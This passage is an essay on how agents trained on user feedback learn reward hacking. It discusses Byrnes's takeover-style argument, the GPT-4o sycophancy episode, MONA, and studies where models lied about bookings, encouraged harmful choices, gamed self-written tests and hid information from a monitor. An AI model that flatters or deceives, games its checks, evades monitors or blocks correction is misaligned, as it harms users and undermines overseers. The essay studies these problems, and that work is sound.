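Reassurance is a harder case. Suppose the assistant tells a user that a sore knee is harmless, and the knee hurts less because the user stops worrying. Pain is an experience, so this is a real improvement even though the assistant only used words. It might also show in other ways, such as better sleep. But if the user has torn a ligament, the same reassurance may relieve the pain just as well while they keep walking on the injury. The pain score is still accurate, but a reward based on it leaves out the damage.

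An assistant can also make users really more satisfied by lowering their expectations. If it tells them that people their age rarely get any fitter, a small gain may delight them, because satisfaction depends partly on what they hoped for. The problem is that the forecast was false. An accurate warning that the first month will be hard could raise satisfaction in the same way, and most users would want to hear it. A designer therefore also needs to know whether the assistant told the truth.

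An assistant can make the average report look too good by asking only on good days. The same bias appears when users skip the question after bad weeks. Asking selectively alters the record without changing the user's state or judgement, even though every answer collected is true. A designer can prevent this by having separate software choose which days to ask.

### When persuasion pays better than treatment

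Suppose an agent's reward is the drop in a user's reported pain score, and the user's pain is at 7. An exercise programme would lower the pain by 2 points, and the user would report this accurately. A persuasive message would lower the reported score by 3 points without changing the pain, so the agent would get a larger reward for the message.

| | Pain the user feels | Pain the user reports | Reward |
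|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Treatment | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Persuasion | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 2 | 5 |

If the assistant can do only one of these, it will learn to send the message. If it can do both, the user will report a 2 while feeling a 5. Collecting more reports would only confirm that the message lowers the scores. The assistant doesn't have to intend to deceive, because it can find the message by trying different wordings and repeating those followed by lower scores.

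The result also depends on how long the effects last. Suppose the treatment keeps the score 2 points lower for five weeks, while the message lowers it by 3 points for only one week. With γ at 0.9, the treatment is worth about 8.2 and the message 3, so a far-sighted agent chooses the treatment. But if the assistant can repeat the message with the same effect in each of the five weeks, the message is worth about 12.3 and the agent chooses it instead.

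An agent can gain more reward by changing someone's standards, even if the person dislikes it at first. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. The total after three exposures is +100, so an agent that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have this kind of objective.

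### Byrnes's argument and Silver's answer

Steven Byrnes expects much worse from agents that can plan and act in the world as well as people can. His argument in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* seems to be this:

Premise 1: The agent's reward depends on people's feedback, or on signs of their happiness and distress.

The reward function depends only on measurable signals, such as a rating or a button press, and not on the well-being they are meant to reflect.

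A sufficiently capable agent could get more reward by forcing people to give good feedback, or by changing them so that they do, than by helping them.

Premise 4: Training makes the agent pursue reward without giving it any concern for people as such.

Premise 5: An agent that can foresee people's attempts to correct it can also prevent them.

Conclusion: A sufficiently capable agent trained in this way will force or shape people's feedback when it gets the chance.

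Unlike Byrnes's objection that every reward available to the two-level scheme is dangerous, this argument applies even if feedback is the whole reward.

Premise 4 is the least obvious, because most people who want approval do not threaten others to get it, and today's chatbots mostly seem kind. Byrnes attributes people's restraint to innate social drives, which he thinks more than 95% of people have, and chatbots' apparent kindness to training on human text, from which they acquire human habits. He expects Silver and Sutton's agents to have neither source of kindness, because they would learn mostly from their own experience. He points out that hunters also work out what an animal wants before they kill it, so an agent that understands people very well might still not be kind to them.

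Premise 4 also assumes that the agent's aims follow its reward closely, but Byrnes explains why they may not. A planning agent usually judges plans with a learned value function, which can be wrong in new situations. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would feel rewarding. An agent might avoid tampering with feedback for a similar reason. It might also acquire some other harmful aim and rewrite its own reward to protect that aim. Byrnes accepts that the two kinds of error could cancel out but sees no reason to expect it.

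Silver had offered an answer in the podcast interview that Byrnes quotes. He argued, as in the paperclip example from his chapter with Sutton, that a system that receives people's signs of happiness and distress would change its reward once it caused distress. He added that "we're not there yet", and he and Sutton concede in the chapter that alignment is not guaranteed. They also acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents work autonomously for long periods, and that agents may become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking.

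Silver's answer works for harm that people notice and can still complain about. It does not address Premise 3, that an agent could remove the signs of distress and leave the cause. After the persuasive message, the user in the example feels a pain of 7 but reports a 4, so the system has less reason to change course than after the treatment. Silver would need a signal that the agent cannot influence, or a reason to think that influencing people would itself cause visible distress. Such distress seems plausible for threats, at least while people can safely report them, but much less plausible for flattery, which people often enjoy.

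### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

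OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

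A small change in the weights can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings 0.3, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.71 to 0.69. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68.

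Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automated tests were also good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". A trial that relies on users' reactions is poorly suited to detecting a model that has learned to please users. The expert testers were better placed to notice the problem because they were judging the model's behaviour more broadly.

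This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it can't show how much the ratings contributed because OpenAI made several changes at once. The users who liked the model may also have rated it accurately, in that they enjoyed the conversation. As with false reassurance, an immediate rating can be true and still leave out the harm. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

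### From simulated users to real ones

A few months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had trained language models, small by today's standards, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the models learned to agree with extreme opinions and encourage harmful choices when this earned approval. In one setting, when the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

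In a therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while it treated almost everyone else appropriately. Average feedback would barely reveal this. If 98% of users give +1 for honest advice and the other 2% give −1, honest advice for everyone earns 0.96 on average. If the 2% instead get the encouragement they want and give +1 for it, the average rises only to 1.

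Two obvious remedies did not work reliably. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data had little effect in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip.

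Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward such behaviour and acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They ran no experiments with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. Their results show what an agent can learn when some people give such feedback, but not how many real people give it.

Later studies with real people and products have found milder problems. For example, people were at first about as satisfied with Liang and colleagues' misleading shopping chatbot as with a more honest one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production team's experience with predicted thumbs-up ratings. The predictions agreed well with the team's main reward model when it compared versions of its chatbot, but the team found them unsuitable as a direct training reward, for four reasons:

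- Users often give no rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and then reward the final answer, so the predictions favour long answers over questions.
- As with Meta's hearts, ratings often come with the good wishes at the end of a conversation, so the predictions favour flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings by recognising the type of request, without assessing the answer.
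- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user already was before the latest answer.

After an experiment failed, the team used the predictions only as additional scores to rank several possible answers. This still favours answers with high predicted ratings, but the model has less opportunity to exploit errors than if it were trained directly on the predictions.

Ratings alone cannot show whether a chatbot has manipulated someone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied people in the US, the UK and India as they discussed public policy, finance or health with an AI system. It measured how often the system used manipulative techniques and, separately, how people's beliefs and behaviour changed when their decisions had real stakes. Researchers could take the same measurements before and after training a model on users' ratings, to test the effect of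 that training much more directly than with simulated users.

The evidence so far bears mainly on the first three premises of Byrnes's argument. Companies do train models on people's reactions, and those reactions miss things that matter to users. Flattery and false claims can get better feedback than honest help. This weakly supports Premise 3, although none of these cases involved force. Premise 4 is harder to test with chatbots because they have learned so much from human text. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, but this does not settle Byrnes's disagreement with Silver over Premise 5, because Byrnes expects such corrections to work for current systems. He also worries that developers will suppress early warning signs and conclude that they have solved the problem. The booking experiment is a small example, since filtering removed the obvious lie but left subtler manipulation.

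### Penalising influence on what people want

A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent changes the user's standards, but this would also penalize changes the user welcomes. Someone who installs a fitness assistant may hate swimming in January and love it by June, and may have hoped for that change from the start. Bob's numbers would fit this user too, with −100 for the first swim and +100 for each later one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can have a different story in which the influence seems desirable. A penalty based only on the numbers therefore could not discourage Bob's conversion without also discouraging the swimming.

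The designer could also judge everything by the user's initial standards. The two objectives are

ratings as the user gives them = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

ratings by initial standards = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here θₜ is the user's cognitive state at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and θ₀ is the user's initial cognitive state. The second objective gives the agent no reason to convert Bob, because the original Bob dislikes every exposure. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, which keeps him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Similarly, an assistant that always used January's standards would never suggest swimming.

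Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either encouraged some undesirable influence or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the best choice. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of whose standards should count.

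### Short horizons and approval in advance

Another way to discourage an agent from changing people's standards is to give it no credit for the later ratings. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with advance approval from an overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent maximises a separate reward at each step:

reward = immediate reward + approval

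The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will improve future prospects. In the fitness example, a physiotherapist could score each weekly plan before the user tries it. Suppose the assistant could send a discouraging message in the first week. Satisfaction that week would fall from 6 to 5, but the user's lower expectations would then raise it to 8 in each of the next seven weeks. Without discounting, an ordinary agent would earn a total of 61 over the eight weeks by sending the message, compared with 48 otherwise. With MONA, sending it would lower the agent's reward by one point and bring no gain unless the physiotherapist approved of it.

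Farquhar and colleagues prove that when such an agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence only the current state and reward, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence later ones. They also tested the method in small artificial environments. In one, an ordinary agent learned to obstruct a camera and then score twice with blocks when it should have scored only once. In another, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

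A drawback of MONA is that the approval must not depend on the observed consequences of the action, which makes it a prejudgement, the kind of reward that Silver and Sutton want to move beyond. When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on outcomes, the agent could again learn to exploit the reward over several steps. MONA also prevents an agent from discovering excellent plans that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems, because the risks it addresses are still limited. Byrnes agrees that unfamiliar long-term plans make an agent both more capable and more dangerous, but he considers MONA too restrictive because he thinks highly capable agents will probably need long-term goals.

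MONA does not stop persuasion within a single step either. If the assistant sends its message just before the Sunday question, it earns the 3 points that week. Under MONA, it also ignores the treatment's benefits in later weeks, unless the physiotherapist considers them when giving approval. Carroll and colleagues warn that a shorter horizon can create new incentives to influence people. The assistant could also try to impress the physiotherapist.

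### Later and independent measurements

If the effect of the persuasive message wears off by Wednesday, a user asked on Wednesday will again report a pain score of 7, and the agent will get no reward for the message. Asking later does not help if the user's standards have changed permanently. In another example by Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health and supports her old habits, and in the end she is truly satisfied. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI plans to do, would not reveal a problem here.

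An independent measurement might, because the assistant would have to influence that as well. Suppose the designer adds a walking test, scored so that the treatment improves the result by 2 points and persuasion does not affect it:

| | Drop in reported pain | Improvement in walking | Sum | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Persuasion | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

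With the sum, treatment earns more than persuasion, but the assistant still earns 3 extra points by adding the message to the treatment. The minimum removes this gain, but it also gives no reward for real pain relief that does not affect walking, such as fewer headaches.

Once the walking test is part of the reward, the assistant may learn to exploit it too, perhaps by suggesting a painkiller just before the test. A designer can keep another measurement out of the reward and use it only as a check, for example by having a nurse phone a few users at random. This is slower and more expensive. It also becomes less informative if the designer keeps adjusting the system until it passes, because the designer is then selecting for systems that pass the check. OpenAI had a check of this kind when its expert testers tried the GPT-4o update, but it gave users' reactions more weight. It has since committed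 to blocking releases over concerns from such checks, even when trials with users look good.

### Rewards that depend on the agent's reasons

All these remedies judge the agent by its actions and their results. In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes argued that such rewards, which he calls "behaviorist", will eventually teach a capable agent to hide what it does. A companion post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, briefly explains why: a designer may want to punish lying, but the reward function can punish only lies that someone detects.

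Suppose a misleading message earns 3 points, and there is a 20% chance that someone notices and deducts 10. The message earns 1 point on average. Raising the deduction to 20 brings the average down to −1, so the agent should stop sending it. But if the agent finds a misleading message that people notice only 5% of the time, it earns 2 points on average. A larger penalty therefore also increases the reward for better concealment.

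Byrnes suggests that the reward should sometimes depend on the agent's thoughts. An assistant could be rewarded for saying "This soreness is normal" because it is true, but penalized for saying it to lower the pain score. He thinks human brains do something similar, as people can feel bad just from thinking about someone's suffering, even if that person is far away and nobody will find out who caused it.

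To reward good intentions, designers would need to identify an agent's reasons reliably, and its written reasoning may not be enough. In one of the MONA experiments, a language model decided on loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in a form the monitor missed. When Williams and colleagues let their models reason in private before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A reward for good intentions could teach a model to produce such justifications more often.

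Byrnes also discusses how closely an agent's motives should fit its reward. Continued training usually makes the fit closer, so the agent also learns to exploit the reward's mistakes. If the training of its motives stopped earlier, the agent might retain a rough desire to help people and never learn that forcing them to give good ratings earns more reward. But a rough desire can be the wrong one, and it would depend heavily on what the agent happened to experience first. Byrnes considers a fixed stopping time too crude and is more interested in pausing this learning in particular situations. He thinks human compassion works this way, because people learn it from others who are present and do not unlearn it when they are alone. He does not yet know how to write a reward function that would give an agent the same stability.
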